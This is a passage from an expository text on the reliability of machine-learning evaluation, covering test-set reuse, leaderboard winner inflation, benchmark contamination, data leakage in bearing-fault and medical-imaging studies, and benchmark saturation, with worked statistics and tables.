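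In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trace most of the drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some unclear images got high acceptance rates by luck and were more likely to be selected. Picking the model with the best score inflates that score in the same way. After the researchers collected new judgements from 40 workers per image and corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

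Neither study rules out harm from reuse. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have raised every model's score on the old test set by a similar amount, which would leave the rankings and the slope unchanged.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison because the new and old test data usually come from the same source. Kaggle divides the hidden test data at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If contestants overfit the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

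*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private test scores was within two percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Even among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting was typically less than one percentage point.

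Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps:

- One had not divided its data at random.
- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.
- One had a public test set of 90 examples.
- The other two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

Four of the five therefore had few independent examples in at least part of the test. Roelofs and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to reuse, because they narrowed among the very best submissions. Small test sets also produce large gaps by chance, and averaging over submissions doesn't remove them, since all submissions are scored on the same split. Because chance can produce such large gaps, these competitions also can't show that reuse was harmless.

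*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Does the reassurance extend to a few hundred examples?

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. The usual test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain 10,000 and 50,000 images. The four Kaggle accuracy competitions with the most submissions had between 3,171 and 530,455 public test examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting through reuse.

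*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites evidence that reusing a test set does less harm when the task has many classes. This may be another advantage of large benchmarks such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A factory's network may only have to separate good parts from defective ones.

The reassurance about scores therefore doesn't apply to test sets of a few hundred examples. The most relevant results are for RTE, where scores were inflated by 1.3 to 2.8 points on about 509 examples. If inflation grows in proportion to the standard error, the same amount of tuning would add about 2 to 4.5 points on 200 examples, which is more than most papers claim as an improvement. Rankings are more reliable than scores, provided that every team tunes equally hard and the models differ by more than the remaining noise.

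According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

### Winners on language-model leaderboards

Selecting the top model on a leaderboard tends to inflate its score even when each developer submits only one model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this difference down to estimate the inflation at the full number of tasks.

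| Benchmark | Tasks | Winner's score | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 3.9 points |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 0.1 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can solve real software problems. Its top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

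To check their correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and retested them on the other half. The winners' scores were 2.4 points too high on average before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. The correction accounts only for the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains, not for inflation from developers who test many versions and submit the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and published only the version with the highest rating. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points. Such a gain may not be all luck, because picking the best of several versions may also give the developer a better model.

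### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score too high because its training data contained the test questions. A larger test set reduces the inflation from selection, but it doesn't help if all of its questions were in the training data. Even a developer who tests only one model can get an inflated score this way.

Public test questions often end up in the web text that developers use for training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training collection and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 32.6% of those in the science test ARC-Challenge. Finding a question there doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

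*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after its answer. Some reproduced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the 164 HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

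When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the reproduced problems without having seen them, and any model may have memorized questions it did not reproduce.

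Researchers can also look for memorization by changing the questions. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have seen the original tasks or trained on similar ones. But the altered tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images were, so we can't tell from the size of the drop how much the models had memorized.

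## Why can thousands of examples carry the information of a few?

Thousands of examples can carry the information of a few when they come from the same few machines, patients or texts. A network tested on 2,000 recordings of ten machines has been tested on only ten machines, so its score is less precise than it would be if each recording came from a different machine. If the training set also contains recordings of those ten machines, the score is probably too high as well.

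### Counting independent examples

Suppose n test examples come in groups of m, such as m recordings of each machine. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two examples from the same group. Scores from different groups are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between examples. Each example has m − 1 partners in its group and a covariance of rσ² with each of them, so the average score has a variance of

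(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

With n independent examples, the variance would be σ²/n. The grouped examples are therefore worth fewer independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For accuracy, r is high if the model tends to get all of a machine's recordings right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is the number of examples when r is 0 and the number of groups when r is 1.

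Take 2,000 segments of vibration recordings from 10 bearings, with 200 segments from each and r = 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the segments are worth about 20 independent examples. For a network with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 13 points, compared with 1.3 points for 2,000 independent segments. Cutting the recordings into more segments would not help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 10/0.5 = 20. Using more bearings would:

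| Correlation r | Effective size of 2,000 segments from 10 bearings | From 100 bearings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 669 | 1,681 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 690 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 190 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

Even a tiny correlation between members of the same group matters when groups are large. According to a calculation in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard error by about 4% in groups of ten but more than triples it in groups of 1,000.

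Tests for language models have the same problem when several questions are about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that allows for such groups without a separate estimate of r:

SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get whole passages right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the increase gives the effective sample size:

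| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, mathematics in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

The formula needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 as the usual minimum, because with fewer groups the standard errors tend to be too small. A test on ten bearings has only ten groups.

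Counting the wrong unit can reverse a decision. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a network for detecting malaria in images of single blood cells. They wanted an upper limit on its error rate after software had restored poor images. To show that restoration helped, the limit had to be below 23.9%, the error rate without it. When they treated 3,605 cells as independent, the limit was 5.4%, well below that threshold. But the cells came from only 30 microscope slides, and using slides as the unit raised the limit to 25.2%, which was too high. Over 200 repeated divisions of the slides, the cell-based limit held only 40 times, while the slide-based limit held every time.

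### Three ways to split bearing recordings

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained or selected using information it would not have in use, which inflates its test score. A common cause is putting examples from the same machine in both the training and test sets. Researchers have studied leakage closely in data from rolling bearings, which support rotating shafts on balls or rollers between two rings. Damage to a ring or a ball changes how the machine vibrates, and a network can learn to detect the change.

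The most widely used dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the dataset's makers cut small faults into bearings, mounted them in a motor test bench, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four motor loads. The dataset has only one set of bearings for each combination of fault type, size and location, and only one pair of healthy bearings.

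Each recording contains at least 120,000 readings, so researchers can cut it into many short segments. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) uses 6,481 segments for training and 2,778 for testing, divided into 14 classes by fault type and severity. CWRU has so few bearings per class that the same bearings almost certainly appear in both sets.

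Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, compare three ways of splitting such data:

- **By segment:** Researchers cut up each recording and put some pieces in the training set and others in the test set. The test pieces then come from the same few seconds of vibration as the training pieces.
- **By operating condition:** Researchers might train on recordings at low motor loads and test on recordings at high loads. This looks demanding, but the same bearings are in both sets.
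- **By bearing:** All the recordings of a bearing go into the same set, so the network has to judge bearings it has never met.

A factory replaces its bearings, so only a split by bearing shows how well the network will work there. With the other two splits, a network can score well by learning each bearing's individual vibration pattern and its label. If researchers recorded a bearing both before and after it was damaged, the network can't tell the correct label from that individual pattern, so having the bearing in both the training and test sets is not necessarily leakage.

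Published studies rarely split by bearing. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025, ten of them picked at random from one engineering journal. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen reported results above 97%, and the other above 94%. The sample is small and only partly random, but an earlier review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 found just six with rigorous splits.

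### A simulation in which the wrong model wins

To show how leakage can mislead, Vieira and colleagues simulated 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings, with 40 samples from each. Every sample consists of 51 numbers. Three depend on the bearing's health, averaging 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones. Each of the other 48 corresponds to one bearing and averages 8 in that bearing's samples, whether the bearing is healthy or faulty. All 51 numbers include random noise with a variance of 1.

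The best way to judge a new bearing is to average its three health numbers and call it faulty if the result is above 0.75. This average has a standard deviation of 1/√3 = 0.577, so the threshold is 0.75/0.577 = 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean. The rule is right 90.3% of the time, and no model can do better on new bearings.

The simulation compared logistic regression with a decision tree. Logistic regression gives every number a weight, so it can learn a separate label for each bearing. The tree applies at most three tests in a row, each on a single number. It can use only a few of the 48 identifying numbers, so with many training bearings it has to rely on the health numbers.

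When the test samples came from the training bearings, scores rose above the 90.3% ceiling and logistic regression looked better than the tree. On new bearings, the tree was better with at least four training bearings, so a researcher who trusted the leaked test would have chosen the wrong model. Adding training bearings improved both models' accuracy on new bearings and reduced the inflation from leakage.

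### Testing one trained model on different bearings

On real data, researchers had already found large drops in performance after switching to a stricter split. Rosa and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy on CWRU fell from 95% to 53% when the data were split by fault size instead of motor load, so that no damaged bearing appeared in both the training and test sets.

However, a stricter split that keeps some bearings only for the test set also leaves fewer bearings for training. The model may then do worse because it has learned from less variety, even if leakage never inflated the earlier score.

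Vieira and colleagues answered this objection by training a network once and changing only the test set. They used a network that had about 172,000 parameters in its standard form, and repeated the experiment on three datasets:

- The University of Ottawa dataset has 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong fault.
- For Paderborn University's dataset, they used 17 bearings, some healthy and some with damage from long running tests. Each has 20 recordings under each of four operating conditions.
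- For CWRU, they trained each network on just three recordings, one for each fault type, all with the same fault size and motor load.

The table gives the AUROC (50% is chance), averaged over the fault types, for networks that received the strength of each vibration frequency as input.

| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 90.2% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
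| Training bearings, under a new condition or with a stronger fault | 94.2% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Unused pieces of the training recordings | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The scores within each column come from the same trained networks, so a lack of training variety can't explain the differences. On CWRU, the type of input mattered little. Without leakage, the network scored 63.2% with the raw signal and 63.9% with the signal's envelope spectrum, which shows how the strength of the vibration rises and falls. On Paderborn, the network also scored 100% on repeat recordings of the training bearings under the same conditions.

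The CWRU result probably overstates the effect of leakage, because the new bearings also had faults of a different size. The Ottawa experiment avoids this problem. When Vieira and colleagues replaced strong-fault recordings of new bearings with strong-fault ones of training bearings, the score rose by 3.9 points. The replacements made up at most a third of the test set. The network had also trained on healthy recordings of the same bearings, so recognising a bearing was not enough to tell whether it was faulty.

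Some evidence suggests otherwise. The paper that introduced the Paderborn dataset reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently with separate bearings in training and testing, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

The objection is right that variety matters. On the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings per fault type from one to four. They kept the total number of training samples about the same by making more passes through the smaller training sets, such as 900 passes through 24 recordings and 600 through 36. The average score on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings. It also rose on Paderborn, CWRU and a fourth dataset, HUST, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, although CWRU allowed only two settings.

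Many recordings of a few bearings are therefore a poor substitute for more bearings. In the main tests with separate bearings, the Paderborn network trained on 880 recordings of 11 bearings and reached 79.6% with its best input, while the Ottawa network trained on 36 recordings of 12 bearings and reached 93.1%. The damage in the Paderborn bearings may be harder to recognise, but the extra recordings evidently did not make up for that.

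### Do larger models gain more from leakage?

Larger models can gain more from leakage because they can memorize more bearings. In the simulation, the number that identifies a bearing is far clearer than the numbers that indicate its health, so a model that can memorize enough bearings fits the training data most easily by recognising them.

Vieira and colleagues suggest that leakage partly explains the popularity of deep networks in this field. They compared their network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest received measurements that engineers had designed for bearing faults. All these scores come from tests on new bearings, using each model's best input:

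| Dataset | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| CWRU | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| HUST | 76.9% | 80.5% |

The network did better than the forest on two datasets and worse on two, so published results based on leaky splits are a poor guide to choosing a type of model. But the comparison doesn't show that the network's size caused its worse results. The two models received different inputs, and Vieira and colleagues did not test the forest with leakage.

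Small models can exploit leakage too. The logistic regression in the simulation has only 52 parameters. *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images* reports that shallow models did about as well as leading networks when slices of the same patients' lung scans could appear in both the training and test sets. When the two sets shared no patients, every model did much worse. To exploit leakage, a model only needs enough capacity for the number of patients or bearings in the data, which is low in a small dataset.

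### Brain scans with random labels

Medical scans consist of many two-dimensional slices, which makes it easy to split them incorrectly into training and test sets. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They split the slices either by person or at random. They also repeated the experiment after giving each person a random diagnosis, applied to all of that person's slices.

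| People and labels | Test accuracy, split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, true labels | 66 to 69% | 94 to 99% |
| 34 people, true labels | 54 to 57% | 99% |
| 200 people, random labels | 49 to 53% | 94 to 96% |

The random diagnoses had nothing to do with the scans, so no network could predict them for new people. But when slices of the same brain were in both the training and test sets, a network could recognise the person and recall the label. Zhang and colleagues' random image labels did not allow this, because the training labels carried no information about the test labels.

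Leakage inflated accuracy most on the smallest dataset. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy on new people fell, but accuracy with leakage stayed the same or rose. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

Published Alzheimer's studies show a similar pattern. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 of them. Studies that clearly split by person reported accuracies of 66 to 90%, while those with a high risk of leakage reported 95 to 99%. The studies used different data and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. The share of high-risk studies was 9.5% in 2022 and 2023, but many papers still don't make clear whether they split by person. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found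 that about 31% of the studies it reviewed used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those that fed them to image networks reported splitting by person.

Leakage can mislead researchers even when it hardly changes the score. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) used 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 slides. Accuracy was 97.1% with a split by cell and 95.6% with a split by slide, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. But with the split by cell, a change to the network's last layer seemed to improve accuracy on images from another site by 7.0 points. With the split by slide, the gain was only 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so the improvement may not have been real.

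### How common leakage is

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include other kinds of leakage, such as using the test data to choose a model's inputs, and don't show what share of all papers is affected, because they cover only fields where someone looked for errors. The problem was widespread in some of those fields. For example, one review of satellite imaging found related examples in the training and test sets of all 17 papers it examined.

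### Choosing the unit to split by

The right unit to split by depends on where people will use the model. Researchers should split by bearing if they will use it on new bearings in a machine from the training data, and by machine if they will use it on new machines. Kapoor and Narayanan add that related examples in the training and test sets are not leakage if the same relationship will exist when the model is used. For example, a clinic that wants to predict future readings for its existing patients can train on their earlier readings if all the test readings come later.

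If a factory hasn't recorded which bearing produced which signal, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor, since each sensor usually sits close to one bearing. But sensors can pick up vibrations from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to keep nearby sensors in the same split or to split by whole machines.

Researchers should split the data before they cut recordings into segments or create altered copies for training. Otherwise, versions of the same recording can end up in both the training and test sets. The validation set should also use bearings that are not in the training set, because familiar bearings favour models that recognise individual bearings over models that detect faults.

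Testing a network on bearings it wasn't trained on does not prevent shortcuts like the dusty lens. If the new bearings come from the same dataset, the network could still score well by detecting electrical interference that affects only the faulty recordings.

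## When does a benchmark stop telling models apart?

A benchmark stops telling the best models apart when too few of its items (single questions or photographs) are ones that some of those models get right and others get wrong. Items that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't affect the ranking because they add the same amount to every score.

### Which items separate models

If k of m models get an item right, the item separates each of those k models from each of the other m − k. The number of pairs it separates is therefore

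k(m − k).

Twelve models make 66 pairs. An item that half of them get right separates 36 of those pairs, an item that only one model misses separates 11, and an item that all of them get right or all get wrong separates none.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied this count to 12 language models and 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models got the same 143 questions right and the same five wrong, so these 148 questions, 36.5% of the test, did not separate any models. Another 134 questions, a third of the test, produced 69% of the separations.

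On average, two of these models differed on 22.9% of the questions, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 √(0.229/406), or about 6.6 percentage points. The models scored between 75.1% and 89.7%, so the test can separate the best from the worst but not most models ranked next to each other.

Deleting the 148 unanimous questions would not help tell the models apart. The gap between the best and worst models would grow from 14.5 points to about 23, but it would still be a difference of 59 questions. McNemar's test would give the same result, because it ignores items on which two models agree. The unanimous questions also help measure how good each model is. If a network catches 60 out of 60 defects, the factory learns the same about its miss rate whether or not every other network catches them too.

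An item can also separate models for the wrong reason. Pall first marked answers by matching them to a reference text, which put DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B last. A second language model, acting as a judge, then accepted 93 of the 99 answers that matching had rejected on three of the four task types. The judge also makes mistakes, but some of the apparent differences in ability probably came from how the models write their answers.

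Image benchmarks also have many items that hardly separate models. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 very different classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images. At least ten classifiers were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. By the same criterion, 54% of the questions on Indian regulation do little to separate models. With both groups of images removed, the classifiers' mistakes overlapped far less, in many cases hardly more than by chance. The strong agreement that Mania and colleagues found between ImageNet models therefore comes largely from images that are easy or hard for all of them.

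A test can fail to separate models even when their scores are low. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request. On SNIPS, a test with only seven categories, 32 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4%, although it averaged 20.8% across all the tests. On 500 examples from MASSIVE, which has 60 categories, no model scored above 80%, but none of the ten comparisons among the five best models was statistically significant.

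### Saturation on 60 language benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if nobody can reliably tell its top models apart and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are far below that level, the benchmark is stagnated. MASSIVE is stagnated for the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested.

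To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/N + s₅(1 − s₅)/N).

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 if the five models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the chance error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. For N, they use the square root of the number of test items, so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results.

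They calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of which they took from the reports of major AI developers. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

In a joint analysis of the benchmarks' properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend with age is not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index even if the top models' scores stay the same.

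Several popular safeguards had no reliable effect:

- **Secret test questions:** Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.
- **Free-form answers:** Benchmarks that require written answers did no better than multiple-choice ones.
- **More languages:** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

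Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising for them, but their data can't establish the cause. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) argues that comparing leaderboard scores doesn't show what in a dataset makes it saturate.

### Testing the index on MATH-500

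MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems. Akhtar and colleagues recorded top-five scores ranging from 99.2%, for OpenAI's o3, to 98.2%, for Claude Opus 4. With N = √500, or about 22, the one-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points. R is then 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

With N = 500, the standard error falls to 0.72 points, R rises to 1.40, and the index drops to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. But the gap still isn't significant, because it would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4 points. The gap is significant only if the index is below about 0.02. If five equally good models were scored on separate tests, the best would lead the fifth by about 1.6 standard errors on average, purely by chance. With the full N, the index would therefore typically be in the low-saturation range even for identical models.

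The choice of N matters for other benchmarks too:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n | Significant with n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | no |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | no |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | yes |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | yes |

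Using the square root makes LiveCodeBench look highly saturated, although the gap between its first and fifth models is 2.9 ordinary standard errors. Leaderboards often combine results from different testing set-ups, so some allowance for extra noise is reasonable, but treating 1,000 questions as 32 is arbitrary. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

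For MATH-500, we can answer this by counting mistakes, without choosing N. o3's score of 99.2% means four wrong answers, and Claude's 98.2% means nine. In the best case for o3, all four of its mistakes are among Claude's nine. It then wins all five disagreements, one short of the six needed for significance. Even a model with a perfect score would win only four disagreements against o3, so single runs on MATH-500 can't show that any model is better than o3.

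More generally, no model can be shown to be better than a leader that makes fewer than six mistakes. If the leader is right 99% of the time, the test needs about 600 items to show that even a perfect rival is better. KolektorSDD reached this point quickly, since the model with a perfect score in 2020 classified only one more photograph correctly than Tabernik and colleagues' best network. The best scores on MVTec AD are also close to perfect.

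### Why better models need larger tests

Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in 20. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that raising it from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but this improvement is much harder to detect. If two models are tested on separate sets of examples, detecting the improvement from 80% to 81% with 80% power takes about 25,000 examples per model, while detecting the one from 98% to 98.1% takes about 300,000.

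Bowman and Dahl put the increase in test size at two orders of magnitude. The smaller gap alone would require 100 times as many examples, but scores near 100% vary less, which brings the factor down to about 12. Testing both models on the same examples reduces the number of examples needed but leaves a similar ratio. If the models disagree on 5% of examples at 80% accuracy, the test needs about 3,900 examples. If they disagree on 0.5% at 98% accuracy, it needs about 39,000. As a rule of thumb, each time the error rate halves, the test has to double in size to detect the same relative improvement.

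A larger test helps only if its labels are more reliable than the models. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 99%, and a model can gain a tenth of a percentage point by reproducing a few of the wrong labels.

Instead of adding more questions, developers can use harder ones. Many find them by keeping only questions that existing models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that this filtering is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. It can remove questions that test skills the task requires but existing models have already mastered. It also favours a new model that makes different mistakes from the old ones, even if it makes just as many.

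### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People who answered the original questions without tools were right 90.8% of the time.

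Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six tries at every question. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. Under this strict standard, a model that makes one mistake in its six tries at one question, and none on the other three questions, scores 33% for the family instead of 100%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries leave out the mistake.

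| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% ± 1.7 | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% ± 2.6 | 63.0% ± 7.6 |

The figures after ± are 95% margins of error. The top five models, listed first in the table, score 96% to 98% on a single try but average only 86% when they have to be right every time. All 18 models score between 98.5% and 100% when they only have to succeed at least once in 16 tries. The same answers can therefore saturate a benchmark on one metric but not on another.

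Requiring consistency spreads the scores out but also increases the chance error. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon grows more than fivefold, from 2.2 points to 11.9, while its standard error more than triples. If the two sets of results were independent, the gap would go from 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance, to 3.0. The 5.5 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are still only 1.6 standard errors, so even the stricter metric doesn't clearly separate the top two.

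Much of the remaining difference between models comes from visual questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers. Among the nine best models, consistency scores span 28 points on visual questions and 15 points on mathematical and rule-following ones.

Bowman and Dahl's objection also applies here, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at everyday requests. The selection probably didn't distort the ranking much by directly targeting the ranked models, since 16 of the 18 came out after question collection ended. Still, new models may share weaknesses with older models from the same company.

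Testers can also examine how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave a language model pairs of correct solutions to easy questions and asked it which came from the more capable model. The paper used these judgements to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than from simply predicting the average ability of the previous half-year's models. But in mathematics and science, the method failed to beat that simple prediction in four of ten half-year periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a method that learns from old models may fail when a new kind of model appears.

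### Solved or merely stuck

Saturation can be a good sign. If a benchmark is a valid test of a task and the top models score close to 100%, they may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and treat saturation as neutral.

MATH-500 probably no longer tells the best models apart. Some of its problems have leaked into training data, which may have raised the scores. But AI has since produced results on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so the best models can presumably solve competition problems they haven't seen. Recent reports on leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer include MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though developers may leave out a score for other reasons. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a new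 model that scored only 90% would have a problem.

LiveBench has an even higher saturation index, but its top models score only about 79%. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have nearly solved from one where their scores have stalled. Some of the 29 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated are therefore only stagnated, and a new kind of model could create clear score differences on them again.

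In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) sorted benchmarks by task and found that highly saturated mathematics tests all have near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests and some tests with ambiguous questions level off well below the maximum. According to Majumdar, the correct answer in these tests depends partly on taste or on information missing from the question, so no model could score 100%.

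Faulty marking can produce the same plateau. OpenAI examined tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that many automatic checks rejected working solutions. An item with a faulty check can look the same as one that is too hard for every model, so someone has to inspect the failures before concluding that the models have reached their limit.

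## Do rankings on small datasets hold on large ones?

Rankings on small datasets often don't hold on large ones, even when the benchmark measures every model precisely. Some models learn quickly from a few hundred examples and then stop improving, while others start badly but keep improving as they get more data. A benchmark with little training data favours the models that learn quickly at first.

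### Crossing learning curves

A learning curve gives a model's error as a function of the number of training examples, n. A simple formula for such a curve is

error = a + b/√n.

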